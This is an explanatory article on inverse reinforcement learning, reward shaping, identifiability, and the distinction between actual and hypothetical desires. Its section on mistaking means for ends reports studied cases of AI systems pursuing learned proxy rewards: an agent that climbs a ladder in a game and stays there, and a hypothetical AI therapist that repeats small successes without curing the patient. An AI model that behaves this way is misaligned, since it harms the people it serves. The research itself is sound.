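# Whether an Agent's Choices Reveal Its Reward Function, and the Difference Between Actual and Hypothetical Desires

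## What does it mean to infer a reward function from choices?

Inferring a reward function from choices means working backwards from what an agent does to a set of numbers that would make its behaviour sensible. The agent may be a person, an animal or a machine. Computer scientists use the method to teach machines human skills, and economists use it to predict how people will respond to changes such as a new tax. Both usually start by assuming that the agent picks what serves its aims, at least roughly. Whether the inferred numbers represent the agent's real aims is a separate question, which also concerns philosophers who write about desire.

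Suppose Ruth leaves a party at ten, when most of the guests will stay past midnight. She may want to sleep before an exam, avoid a former boyfriend who has just arrived, or relieve a babysitter. An observer would see the same departure in each case. Ruth's beliefs matter too, since she might be enjoying herself and leave only because she wrongly thinks the last bus goes at a quarter past ten. Pettit (1998), in *Desire*, sets out an account that defines desire by its role, which is to combine with belief to produce action. If that account is right, a single action constrains only the combination of belief and desire, so an observer who is free to adjust Ruth's beliefs can credit her with many different desires.

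### States, actions, rewards and values

The standard terms for such cases come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error from feedback on its performance.

A *state* is everything about the situation that matters to the decision, such as the hour, how tired Ruth is, who is in the room, and whether she has an exam in the morning. An *action* is something she can do in that state, such as stay or leave. Her *policy* is her full pattern of behaviour, covering every evening she might find herself in. A policy can involve chance. The entry on reinforcement learning in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of a diner who goes to a favourite restaurant 90% of the time and elsewhere the rest, and Ruth might likewise leave early on nine Fridays out of ten. After each action the world moves to a new state, with probabilities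 that depend on the old state and the action. Leaving at ten, for example, makes a rested morning likely but not certain. Mathematicians call this a Markov decision process.

The *reward function*, r(s,a), gives a number to each action a in each state s. This number covers only the action's immediate reward. The action's later effects are counted in later rewards, which are multiplied by the *discount factor*, γ, once for every step of delay. The discount factor is a number between 0 and 1.

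Suppose staying gives Ruth a reward of 3 tonight and −4 tomorrow, when she sits the exam half asleep, while leaving gives her 0 tonight and 2 tomorrow. If γ, the weight on tomorrow's reward, is 0.9, staying comes to 3 + 0.9 × (−4) = −0.6 and leaving comes to 0 + 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, so she leaves. If γ is 0.1, the totals are 2.6 and 0.2, so she stays. (The two options tie at γ = 0.5.) Her choice changes with γ even though her rewards stay the same.

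Those totals are *values*. The value of an action, Q(s,a), is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of whatever state comes next, averaged over the states that might come next. The value of a state, V(s), is what the agent can expect from there onward, and for an agent that chooses perfectly this equals the Q of its best action:

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ × (expected V of the next state)

People often confuse reward with value, which is a serious mistake when inferring a reward function from choices. In the example with γ at 0.9, staying has a higher reward than leaving (3 against 0) but a lower value. An observer who sees Ruth leave and concludes that she likes the walk home better than the party has mistaken value for reward.

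Reinforcement learning ordinarily starts with a reward function and looks for a policy that earns a high total reward. This works very well in chess because the reward function is obvious. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) gives it as 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. Programs that started from these rewards and played against themselves became stronger than every human player.

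### The inverse problem

Nobody can write down the reward function for most of what people do, so researchers reversed the problem and asked which reward function the agent's behaviour would be good for. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, posed the question in a three-page abstract, *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments* (1998). *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) gave the first algorithms. In that paper, the observer knows how the world responds to actions, and knows either the agent's entire policy or, more realistically, a limited number of recorded episodes. The observer assumes that the behaviour is optimal and tries to recover r. Both the problem and the methods for solving it are called *inverse reinforcement learning*, or IRL.

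Ng and Russell had two uses in mind. The scientific use was to find out what reward function a natural system, such as a person or an animal, is optimising, since it can't be observed directly. A lecture from McGill University (2024) mentions foraging bees and singing birds as animals whose behaviour researchers might model this way. The practical use was apprenticeship learning, in which a machine watches a skilled person, infers what the person is aiming at, and trains itself towards that aim. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* (2018) illustrates this with driving. To write a driver's reward function by hand, an engineer would have to list everything a good driver cares about and decide how to weigh each item, such as how much more a pedestrian matters than a stop sign. It is easier to record people driving and estimate the weights from the recordings.

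These two uses set different standards of success. Someone building a car can accept any reward function that produces good driving in all the conditions the car will meet. The biologist wants the bee's actual reward function, so a different function that predicts the same flights is still wrong. The difference matters because, as Ng and Russell noted, many reward functions fit the same behaviour. In econometric terms, the biologist hopes the data will *identify* the reward function, meaning that only one is compatible with unlimited data of that kind and the stated assumptions. Identification is a stronger condition than a good fit, and watching the bee for longer will not always achieve it.

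Engineers often copy an agent's behaviour without inferring a reward function. Copying doesn't require the assumption that the agent is good at getting what it wants, but a copy is of little use once circumstances change. Someone who has learned only that Ruth leaves at ten can't predict what she will do at a party that starts at noon, but someone who knows that she wants eight hours' sleep can make a decent guess. Ng and Russell accordingly called the reward function the "most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". According to *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), it can still be used when the learner's world contains some extra states that the demonstrator's world lacked.

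The assumption of optimal behaviour is too strong for people. Ruth might misread the clock, or leave out of habit and regret it at the bus stop. A more careful observer therefore treats the *planner* as unknown too. The planner is whatever turns a reward function into behaviour, including errors and biases. But not every irregularity is an error. Rawat and Rust point out that a perfect chooser would almost always have one best action in a given state and would take it every time, while real people vary. Economists usually explain this variation by assuming that the agent sees more of the state than the observer does. On the one Friday in ten when Ruth stays late, her exam may have been cancelled without anyone at the party knowing.

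Economists had been making this kind of inference for sixty years before computer scientists took it up. In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed to study consumers through their purchases, without trying to measure the satisfaction they got. If a shopper can afford either of two baskets of goods, A or B, and buys A, her choice reveals a preference for A over B. A *revealed preference* in this sense is a preference that an observer attributes to an agent because of what it chose. Samuelson added a consistency condition that a shopper who has once chosen A over B should not choose B on another day when she can also afford A. In 1967 Sydney Afriat proved that if a finite record of purchases passes a somewhat more elaborate test of this kind, it fits some utility function, meaning a rule for scoring baskets under which the shopper always buys the best she can afford. The method's weakness is that the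 observer has to know what the alternatives were. Ruth's departure reveals a preference for leaving over staying, but if she thought that staying meant missing the last bus and walking home, she turned down a different option from the one the observer has in mind.

Samuelson's shopper makes one purchase at a time. Later economists extended the approach to people whose present choices affect their future ones, and called it *dynamic discrete choice*. Rawat and Rust show that the mathematics of these models is closely related to that of IRL, although the two developed from separate starting points. Economists and machine learning researchers still use them for different purposes. One group of economists estimated what Danish households want from their cars, using data from when Denmark taxed new cars about as heavily as any country in the world, then computed how the same households would behave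 under tax rates that Denmark had never tried. A machine learning team working with Google Maps inferred a route preference function with 360 million parameters from 110 million trips, and used it to recommend better routes. Rawat and Rust believe this is the largest published real-world application of IRL.

### Three things called "the reward function"

The Google Maps function is a useful summary of what drivers do, though nobody thinks a driver has its 360 million numbers in her head. Researchers also use "reward function" to mean at least two other things.

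"Reward function" can mean the feedback that trained the agent, which is more clearly called the *reward signal*. In the simplest learning rule in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, the agent compares the reward it got with the reward it expected and moves its expectation part of the way towards the result. If Ruth expected a party to be worth 3 and it turned out to be worth 1, and she moves halfway, she will expect 2 next time. The signal changes her even if she doesn't want it or notice it. For animals the basic signals include sugar, water and pain, though it is still not known exactly what fills the role of the reward function in an animal's learning. A machine's designers supply its signal, and they may choose a poor one. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of the automatic scores engineers use to grade translation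 programs. These scores are a poor measure of what a user wants from a translation, and a program that optimises them directly produces degenerate results.

The third thing is what the agent wants. All three can differ in one person. Suppose that when Ruth was sixteen, her father shouted at her whenever she came in after eleven, so she got into the habit of leaving early. The shouting was the reward signal. The numbers that best summarise her choices today give leaving at ten a higher value than staying. She wants to be in bed, and she has not thought about her father's temper in years. From here on, "reward function" on its own means the numbers that summarise an agent's choices, "reward signal" means what trained the agent, and "desire" means what the agent wants.

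The question of whether choices reveal an agent's reward function can therefore have three answers. Choices bear most directly on the summary, because the observer constructs it to match them. An observer may not need choices to learn the reward signal, since the engineers who trained a machine can look up what they rewarded. Desire is harder because philosophers disagree about what it is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) begins with Nora, who wants tea. She will typically make herself a cup, but she will also find the thought of tea pleasant and find her mind returning to it. The most widely held theory is that wanting something is just being disposed to take whatever actions one believes likely to bring it about. This makes desire quite similar to the summary of choices. Other philosophers consider the pleasure essential, which makes choices indirect evidence of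 desire. The philosopher Timothy Schroeder identifies desires with the mechanisms that drive reward-based learning, which makes desire more like the reward signal.

Even people who accept the first theory need to distinguish the summary from the desire. If a woman has a steady tendency to stutter, a reward function fitted to her speech with no allowance for error would give stuttering a high score, even though she does not want to stutter.

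Numbers may also be the wrong way to represent aims. Many researchers accept the reward hypothesis, which holds that all goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising a reward signal. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) counts this among the assumptions the field has accepted without examining enough.

### Actual, hypothetical and idealised desires

An *actual desire* is one that the agent has now. It is *occurrent* if it is active at the moment, like Ruth's wish for her bed while she looks for her coat. It is *standing* if the agent has it while it is inactive. Ruth has wanted her sister to recover from an operation all evening, even during the half hour when she thought only about the music. Actual desires need not affect behaviour. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Janet craves a yellow mango but has none in the house and is not willing to go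 shopping.

A *hypothetical desire* is one that an agent would have under stated conditions, whether or not she has it now. For example, if Ruth had drunk four glasses of wine, she would want to keep dancing. This differs from a standing desire, which the agent already has but which is inactive; the sober Ruth may have no wish to dance. It also differs from a present desire about a possible situation. Ruth may now want somebody to put her in a taxi if she ever gets that drunk. That desire is actual, and it conflicts with her hypothetical desire to keep dancing that same evening. Philosophers and economists dispute how much Ruth's sober choices reveal about the hypothetical desire.

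An *idealised desire* is a hypothetical desire whose stated conditions are improvements, such as full information or careful reflection. Ruth does not know that her friends have arranged a toast to her at eleven. If she knew, she would want to stay.

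## If an agent chooses well, how much of its reward do its choices fix?

Choices are easiest to interpret when the agent makes no systematic mistakes. Suppose Ruth reads the clock correctly, knows how tired she will be tomorrow, and weighs tonight against tomorrow the same way every Friday. Suppose also that the observer has an unlimited record of her evenings, and knows her discount factor and how likely each action is to lead to each new state. Even then, the observer can't work out her reward function, because her choices determine how much more she values one action than another, and many reward functions produce the same differences.

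### Choices fix differences in value

An agent that always takes its best action reveals very little about its reward function. If Ruth left early every Friday, the observer would know that leaving had at least as high a value as staying, but not how large the difference was. A reward function that gave the same reward for everything would also fit her behaviour, because every action would then be optimal.

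An observer learns more from an agent whose choices vary. The usual model of such an agent is the *softmax* rule, which makes better actions more likely without ruling any out:

π(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a)/σ) / Σ exp(Q(s,a′)/σ)

Here π(a|s) is the probability that the agent takes action a in state s, and the sum in the denominator runs over every action available in that state. The noise level, σ, sets how loosely the agent's choices follow its values. In the earlier example with γ at 0.9, leaving was worth 1.8 to Ruth and staying was worth −0.6. She leaves on 92% of Fridays if σ is 1 and on 62% if σ is 5. As σ shrinks towards zero, she leaves on practically all of them.

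Economists and computer scientists derive this rule from different assumptions. Economists assume, as before, that the variation comes from things only Ruth can see, and that the effect of these things on her rewards follows a particular probability distribution. Computer scientists assume that the agent gets a bonus for keeping its behaviour random. Rawat and Rust show that both versions lead to the same choice probabilities, so the observer can use the formula under either interpretation. As economists, though, they doubt that people care how random their own behaviour is.

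The sum at the bottom is the same for every action in a given state, so it cancels when the observer compares two actions:

σ log(π(a|s)/π(a′|s)) = Q(s,a) − Q(s,a′)

*Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) credits this step to the economists Joseph Hotz and Robert Miller, who used it in 1993 to estimate people's preferences without re-solving the whole decision problem for each guess at those preferences. If Ruth leaves on nine Fridays out of ten, the odds are 9 to 1, and the logarithm of 9 is about 2.2. With σ at 1, leaving is therefore worth about 2.2 more to her than staying. The formula doesn't give either value itself, or separate what she gets tonight from what she expects tomorrow. It also gives the difference only in units of σ, because doubling both σ and all of Ruth's rewards wouldn't change her behaviour. The observer has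 to assume a value for σ, and the examples below use 1 unless stated otherwise.

### Rewards that fit the same choices

For any softmax agent, the reward function σ log π(a|s) fits its choices perfectly, where π(a|s) is how often the agent takes action a in state s and σ is the noise level. If every future state is worth nothing to an agent with this reward function, then Q(s,a) is just σ log π(a|s), and the softmax rule gives exactly the observed frequencies. Future states are indeed worth nothing to this agent, because the value of a state in the softmax model is σ log Σ exp(Q(s,a)/σ). Here the sum is the total probability of all actions, which is 1, so the value is σ log 1 = 0.

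If Ruth leaves 92% of the time, this formula gives her a reward of −0.09 for leaving and −2.49 for staying. Her actual rewards that night were 0 for leaving and 3 for staying. The formula reproduces her behaviour exactly, but it wrongly implies that she dislikes parties and doesn't care about her exam. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) points out that many IRL methods tacitly assume a short-sighted agent of this kind.

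There are infinitely many other reward functions that fit. Take any function h that gives a number to each state, and replace the true reward r with

r_h(s,a) = r(s,a) + γE[h(s′)] − h(s)

where E[h(s′)] is the average of h over the states that might come next. The agent collects a bonus for the state it is heading to and pays a charge for the state it is in. Suppose that this lowers the value of every state s by h(s). The value of an action is then

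Q_h(s,a) = r(s,a) + γE[h(s′)] − h(s) + γE[V(s′) − h(s′)] = Q(s,a) − h(s)

The two terms in h(s′) cancel, so every action in state s loses the same amount of value, h(s). The state's value therefore also falls by h(s), as we supposed. The differences between actions stay the same, so the agent's choices do too.

Computer scientists call this *reward shaping*. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell worked it out in 1999 as a way to speed up a machine's learning with extra rewards that leave its best policy unchanged. Cao and colleagues prove that in a single environment, shaped versions of the true reward are the only reward functions that fit a softmax agent, and that there is exactly one for every possible assignment of values to states. (The reward σ log π(a|s) is the one where h equals the true V.) Counting the unknowns gives the same result. With two states and two actions, there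 are four rewards to find, but the policy gives only two independent numbers because the probabilities in each state must add up to 1. The observer is always short by one number per state, however long the record of choices is.

### A café with a locked door

Let state A be the pavement outside a café and state B a table inside. In each state, the agent can stay or move to the other. Only staying at the table earns a reward, which is 1 per step, and γ is 0.9. Suppose h(A) = 0 and h(B) = 10. The table below compares the true reward with the alternative reward this h produces, and gives the value of each action for an agent with almost no noise.

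| Action | True reward | Alternative reward | Value, true | Value, alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in A | 0 | 0 | 8.1 | 8.1 |
| Move from A to B | 0 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Stay in B | 1 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Move from B to A | 0 | −10 | 8.1 | −1.9 |

Under both rewards, moving beats staying by 0.9 in A, and staying beats moving by 1.9 in B. More noise would change these gaps, but by the same amount under both rewards. So the two agents behave identically, although one likes sitting in the café and the other gets nothing from sitting there but loves walking in and hates walking out. The second agent can't profit by going in and out repeatedly, because 9 for going in and −10 for coming out one step later add up to 9 − 0.9 × 10 = 0.

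Suppose the door is now locked, so that an agent who tries to move from A stays on the pavement, and both reward tables are unchanged. Under the true reward, trying the door makes no difference, so the agent is indifferent and tries about half the time. Under the alternative, it gets 9 for every failed attempt and never incurs the penalty for leaving. With σ at 1, it would try the door about 8,000 times for every time it waited. Trying the door forever is worth 90 under the alternative reward, so leaving the table is worth −10 + 0.9 × 90 = 71. An agent already at the table would therefore leave the only place where it gets true reward to try the locked door.

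Economists have worried about this sort of failure since at least 1976. Robert Lucas argued that year that people change how they make decisions whenever the government changes its policy, so a model fitted to their old behaviour can't be trusted under the new policy. Cao and colleagues cite him to explain why finding *some* reward function that fits is often not enough.

Rewarding the agent for trying the door when it never gets inside might seem unfair, and Ng, Harada and Russell in fact attached their bonus to the state the agent reaches. Then a failed attempt earns nothing, and the prediction is correct even when the door is locked. But as long as the door always opens, trying to go in and getting in are the same event, so we can't tell from the agent's choices which of the two earns the 9. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement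 Learning*, let the reward depend on the state reached as well as on the action, and find structure in the problem that the analysis by Cao and colleagues leaves out.

### What restores identification

Economists usually supply the one number per state that choices leave undetermined by assuming they already know the reward for one action in each state, called an *anchor action*. Suppose the observer of the café knows that moving gives a reward of 0 in both directions. Only h = 0 everywhere keeps both rewards at 0, so the observer recovers the true reward.

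If the observer instead assumes that staying has reward 0 in both places, because doing nothing seems neutral, the only h that fits is h(A) = 0 and h(B) = 10. The observer then recovers the alternative reward, which goes wrong when the door locks. That reward fits the observed choices perfectly, so the observer could not detect the mistake from them. Rawat and Rust call the anchor assumption "far from innocuous" for this reason.

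An anchor is more convincing when something other than the choices supports it. Rawat and Rust describe a study by Lee and colleagues (2026) of people who read serialized fiction and pay for some episodes. Readers can always quit, and Lee and colleagues set the reward for quitting, and for everything after it, at zero. This let them separate how much readers enjoy an episode from how much they look forward to the next one, and then estimate what would happen if the publisher moved the paywalls. The anchor is sensible, although readers who quit do something else with their time, which may be worth more to some than to others.

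The observer can also watch the agent in a second environment, such as the one with the locked door. If the agent tries the door half the time, trying and waiting must give the same reward in A, so h must give A and B the same number. The reward is then known up to a constant added to every reward, which doesn't affect the choices here. (It can matter if the agent can end its rewards, as a later section on pain explains.) Cao and colleagues prove that, in general, watching the agent in two environments, or under two discount factors, fixes the reward up to a constant if the two are different enough. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) states this condition in terms of shaping. No shaped version of the reward may fit the behaviour in both environments, except those that differ from it by a constant.

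This method assumes that the agent has the same reward function in both environments. That's plausible for a robot, but a person who keeps finding the café locked may stop liking it. The observer also has to know how each environment responds to actions. Cao and colleagues warn that if the two environments are nearly alike, small errors in the measured frequencies can cause large errors in the inferred reward.

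An experimenter who can design the agent's environments can learn much more about its reward. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) consider an agent that makes no errors and whose reward depends only on its current state. They first offer it choices between pairs of states, as in a knockout tournament, to find the states it likes best and least. Then, for each remaining state, they let the agent choose between staying there forever and taking a gamble that leads permanently to either the worst state or the best. They adjust the odds until the agent is indifferent. If this happens when the gamble has a 30% chance of the worst state, the state being tested is worth 0.7 on a scale from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best.

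The number of experiments needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of states, so a large problem needs few more than a small one. The zero point and units of the reward scale remain arbitrary, but Amin and Singh consider this no more important than the choice between counting in dollars or cents. The exception is that no experiment can rule out that an agent is indifferent to everything, since such an agent might do anything.

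Amin and Singh admit that nobody can rearrange an agent's world this freely, so they also tested an experimenter who can only build walls in a maze. An agent that always takes the shortest route to square x might care only about x, or might also like a square y that it passes on the way. A new maze with x far away and y close by can show which is true. They simulated mazes with a hundred squares and rewards between 0 and 10. When they tried many ways of inferring the rewards from one maze, even the best got some square wrong by more than 5.

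The last option is to restrict the form of the reward, for example by assuming that it depends only on the state. In the café, moving from A and staying in B both take the agent to the table, while the other two actions take it to the pavement. If only the state mattered, the gap between the two actions would be the same in A as in B. The observed gaps are 0.9 and 1.9, so the observer can tell that the assumption is false. This is an advantage over anchor actions, where a false assumption can fit the observed choices perfectly.

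But even if the reward depends only on the state, the agent's choices may not determine it. Suppose that every possible path alternates between day and night. Adding c to every daytime reward and subtracting c/γ from every night-time reward would then leave the agent's behaviour unchanged. Cao and colleagues work out which environments avoid this problem.

Deadlines can help an observer identify the reward if it stays the same over time. On the last step, the agent has no later choices to plan for, so if the observer knows what each final state is worth, the agent's choices directly reveal the differences in immediate reward. Its behaviour on earlier steps can then determine the rest of the reward up to a constant, as long as its actions have varied enough effects.

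Economists more often assume that the reward follows a formula with a few unknown weights, such as one for price and one for distance. If there are few enough weights, the choices can determine them all, but the weights will be wrong if the formula is wrong.

All of this assumes we know the agent's discount factor and its beliefs about the world. Economists generally assume that people's beliefs match the actual probabilities, which Rawat and Rust describe as a strong assumption. When the reward is obvious, researchers can instead infer beliefs from choices. A server in tennis wants to win the game, so Anderson and colleagues (2025) set the reward at 1 for a win and 0 otherwise, and inferred professionals' beliefs about their chances from their serves.

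### Predictions that survive without identification

An observer who can't identify the reward can still safely predict some of the agent's choices. Suppose the café starts charging 2 for every step spent at the table. The reward for staying in B is now −1 under the true reward function and −2 under the alternative. Leaving beats staying by 1 under both, so the observer can use either one to predict that the agent will leave. The same holds for any change that adds known amounts to the rewards and doesn't change the effects of actions, because the terms in h still cancel.

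A proportional change is riskier. If the coffee gets worse and sitting at the table becomes half as rewarding, the true reward for staying falls from 1 to 0.5. The alternative reward for staying is 0, and half of 0 is still 0, so an observer using the alternative would predict no change in behaviour. Changes in what actions lead to, such as a locked door, are risky for the same reason as before.

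Evidence from several environments can also make a prediction reliable without fully identifying the reward function. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) studies agents who share a reward function but differ in their environments or patience. According to Rawat and Rust, it proves that if the environments differ in the right way, the inferred reward will work in a new environment even when the observer hasn't fully identified it.

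### How algorithms pick one reward

An IRL program has to return a single answer, so it needs a rule for choosing among the rewards that fit. Ng and Russell's early method chose the reward that made the agent's actions beat the alternatives by the widest margin, and it favored rewards that were zero in most states. This method works badly when the demonstrator sometimes makes poor choices.

*Maximum-entropy IRL*, which Brian Ziebart and colleagues introduced in 2008, starts from a list of features that might matter to the agent, such as a route's distance and steepness. It finds the most random policy that matches the agent's average total for each feature, because a less random policy would require assumptions that the data don't support. The result is a softmax policy whose reward is a weighted sum of the features. The program starts with guessed weights, computes how an agent with those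 weights would behave, and adjusts them until the feature totals match the recorded ones. Ziebart's team tested the method on taxi drivers in Pittsburgh and correctly predicted nearly 80% of the routes they had held back. But if the features are rich enough to express reward shaping, the same behavior still fits more than one reward.

*Adversarial* methods train two neural networks against each other. One learns to distinguish the recorded behaviour from an imitator's, and the other, the imitator, learns to produce behaviour that the first classifies as recorded. The imitator can become very good, but the score it learns from depends on the training environment. When Fu and colleagues (2018) disabled two legs of a simulated four-legged ant, the imitator failed completely.

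Fu and colleagues' method, adversarial IRL, splits the score into a reward g and a shaping term γh(s′) − h(s), then keeps only g. An ant trained on g learned to crawl on its remaining legs. Fu and colleagues could guarantee that g is the true reward, up to a constant, only if actions have deterministic effects and the reward depends only on the state. Cao and colleagues found that these conditions are not enough on some readings, and supplied a corrected version. If the reward also depends on the action, a change in g can cancel a change in h. Lee and colleagues used adversarial IRL for their fiction readers and needed the anchor to make it work.

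### Mistaking means for ends

In the café example, the alternative reward function rewards the agent for walking in, which is only a means of getting to sit down. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) study what happens when a machine mistakes a person's means for ends. In their first example, Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream in front of an AI assistant. The assistant should cook vegetables more often if she likes them, but look for healthier ice cream if she dislikes them and eats them for her health.

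Their main example has three states. The common state gives no reward and is hard to leave, since each attempt succeeds with only a small probability, ε. It leads to an instrumental state, which gives a reward of −1 per step. The agent can stay there indefinitely or move on to the terminal state, which gives a large reward, M, and sends the agent back to the start. The person wants the highest average reward per step, so the agent should keep moving. The worst it can do is stay in the instrumental state forever, receiving −1 per step.

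Suppose M is 100 and ε is 1 in 100. A full circuit takes 102 steps on average and earns 99, or about 0.97 per step. Now suppose the machine's learned reward function is correct except that it gives the instrumental state M/20, which is 5, instead of −1. Under the learned function, a circuit earns only about 1.03 per step, while staying in the instrumental state earns 5 per step. The machine therefore stays there, and the person gets the worst possible result. Marklund and colleagues prove that this happens however small the share of value mixed into the learned reward, as long as M is large enough and ε small enough.

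A machine could easily learn such a reward from choices. In a common method, which Christiano and colleagues published in 2017, a person picks the better of two short clips of behaviour. The method treats the choice as a comparison of the total reward within each clip. But people look ahead, and will prefer a clip that ends somewhere promising. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people do this, and each clip shows a single step from the same starting point, then with unlimited data the program learns V, the value of each state, and treats it as the reward. In the three-state example, M then needs to be only slightly above 1 for the machine to get stuck. With longer clips, the program learns a mixture of reward and value.

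Reward shaping doesn't cause this trouble while the environment stays the same, because it later subtracts the h(s) it added for reaching each state. A machine that treats V as the reward gets V(s) with no later subtraction, so it can collect the same reward again and again. Knox and colleagues (2024) studied programs that learn Q − V instead, which for a softmax agent is the reward σ log π(a|s) from earlier in this section. The best policy under that reward is still the right one, but when the programs learned the reward only approximately, as they do in practice, the resulting agents performed poorly.

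Marklund and colleagues think the problem is likely when an agent can't often visit the states with high reward but can visit promising, unrewarding states as often as it likes. They imagine an AI therapist for patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder. A human therapist might ask a patient to resist washing their hands for a minute, then for longer. An AI that had learned to value the one-minute successes could keep producing them indefinitely rather than cure the patient, who would then stop coming.

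Their theorem covers only the three-state example, and they expect that real learned rewards will rarely be the exact blend of reward and value that it assumes. Their best practical evidence comes from the video game Montezuma's Revenge, where the player must use a ladder to reach a key. Ibarz and colleagues (2018) trained an agent on a reward function learned from people's judgements, and the agent climbed to the top rung and stayed there. In a video of the run, the learned reward is high as the agent climbs. This suggests that the program learned to reward a step towards the key as if that step were worth having in itself, although one game can't show how common the problem is.

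## Can an observer separate what an agent wants from the mistakes it makes?

Suppose Ruth leaves the party without her umbrella whenever the rain has stopped by ten. Her friends would say she wants to go to bed and has forgotten the umbrella. An observer who assumes she chooses well has to conclude that she wants to leave it behind on those nights. The softmax rule doesn't help much, because it allows only for random errors, and Ruth forgets the umbrella every time the rain stops. The observer has to infer both her desires and her mistakes from the same behaviour.

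### Any reward can explain any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe the problem with one equation:

p(R) = π

R is the reward function, π is the policy, and p is the planner, which contains all of Ruth's forgetfulness, haste and miscalculation. The observer knows π completely, including what Ruth would do in situations that never come up, and looks for a planner and a reward function that together produce π.

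Armstrong and Mindermann first prove that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. For example, a planner could ignore its reward function and always produce Ruth's policy. Ruth would then leave at ten without her umbrella whether the reward function was for sleep, money or being bitten by dogs. So an observer who assumes nothing about the planner can't use her behaviour to rule out any reward function.

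The policy π already covers what Ruth would do in every environment, so watching her in a second one can't help here, although it can reduce the ambiguity that comes from reward shaping. Paul Christiano calls a problem like this the "easy" goal inference problem, since the observer has unlimited computing power and unlimited data about human behaviour. A machine in that position could copy Ruth perfectly, but it would forget the umbrella too. Christiano says the hard part is finding a policy better than Ruth's. To do that, the machine has to identify which of her actions were mistakes.

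A machine that guesses what Ruth wants could serve her badly. Using a theorem by Everitt and colleagues, Armstrong and Mindermann show that whatever the machine does on her behalf, there is some reward function under which it does very badly. Under that function, the machine falls short of the best possible result by at least half the largest shortfall that any policy could have under any reward function. Ruth's behaviour can't rule out that reward function either.

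The table below gives five accounts of Ruth. All of them predict her behaviour perfectly.

| Account | What Ruth wants | How she chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Sensible | To sleep, and to keep her umbrella | Competently, except that she forgets things she isn't using |
| Fixed habit | Nothing | She follows a routine that no reward could change |
| Greedy | To do whatever she is doing, including leaving the umbrella | She takes the action with the highest immediate reward |
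| Anti-greedy | To do anything except what she is doing | She takes the action with the lowest immediate reward |
| Sensible, reversed | To be exhausted, and to lose her umbrella | Just as the sensible Ruth would if she wanted the opposite |

Armstrong and Mindermann call the three accounts in the middle *degenerate*. The fixed-habit account gives every action a reward of 0 and puts all of Ruth's behaviour in the planner. The greedy account puts her behaviour in the reward function instead, giving 1 to whatever action her policy takes in each state and 0 to every other action, so the planner only has to pick the action with the highest reward. The anti-greedy account changes the 1s to −1s and has the planner pick the action with the lowest reward, which means that Ruth always does what she least wants to do.

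### Why the simplest explanation doesn't win

When many theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. An observer might hope to dismiss the degenerate accounts in the same way. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a full description of something.

Suppose the shortest program for the sensible account is 10,000 lines long. Running the sensible planner on the sensible reward produces Ruth's policy, so a slightly longer program can output that policy. A few more lines turn it into the fixed-habit account, whose planner ignores the reward and follows the policy. The greedy account instead needs a few lines to assign a reward of 1 to whatever the policy does, and a short loop to find the action with the highest reward. The same reasoning applies to any account that fits her behavior,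 including the shortest one, so no account can be more than a few lines shorter than the degenerate ones.

Reversing the sensible account adds even less complexity. It takes two minus signs, one on the reward and one inside the planner, which cancel and leave the predicted behavior unchanged. The observer therefore can't use simplicity to determine whether Ruth wants to keep her umbrella or lose it.

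Both proofs assume a programming language in which these extra steps are short. A designer could make the one-character program "0" stand for the sensible account and make every other account take millions of characters. Simplicity would then give the right answer, but only because the designer already knew it. Armstrong and Mindermann count a language as reasonable if the extra steps add no more than some fixed length that seems low. They admit that this standard relies on intuition and that defining a reasonable language is a long-standing open problem. Ordinary programming languages seem to meet the standard easily, so objecting to this assumption does little to weaken the argument.

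They also claim that the sensible account is more complex than the degenerate ones, so a preference for simplicity would count against the truth. They call this a conjecture and give arguments for it, but no proof. One argument is that a sensible account has to state how large each bias is. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was stronger for chocolate than for wine, so a full account of those people would need numbers for both. Another argument is that people disagree about what counts as a mistake. Slovic and Tversky found in 1974 that people disagreed about which choice was rational in a well-known puzzle about gambles, and that some changed their minds after hearing an argument. An account that settles such disputes contains information that isn't in the behaviour. Finally, people have looked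 for a simple theory of human rationality for thousands of years and haven't found one.

These arguments are suggestive, but they mostly show that human judgements about rationality are complicated. Ruth's brain presumably does use something like her wishes to produce her behaviour, so the shortest program for her policy might use them too, and the sensible account might then be only a little longer than that program. Even then, the observer couldn't use simplicity to settle what she wants, because the proof shows that the sensible account ties with its reverse.

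Changing the measure of simplicity doesn't seem to help. Armstrong and Mindermann sketch a proof that the fixed-habit account still does well if slow programs count as more complex. Requiring only the planner to be simple favours the greedy account, and requiring only the reward to be simple favours the fixed habit. A rule that the two be about equally complex would still allow an account that treats half of Ruth's life as habit and the other half as greed.

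### Assumptions about rationality

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer needs *normative assumptions* about which rewards are likely, or about what roughly rational behaviour looks like. The observer can't learn these from behaviour alone. Armstrong and Mindermann compare the problem to David Hume's argument that facts about what is can't establish what ought to be. They infer that people already share such assumptions, because people often agree when they judge one another's wishes and mistakes.

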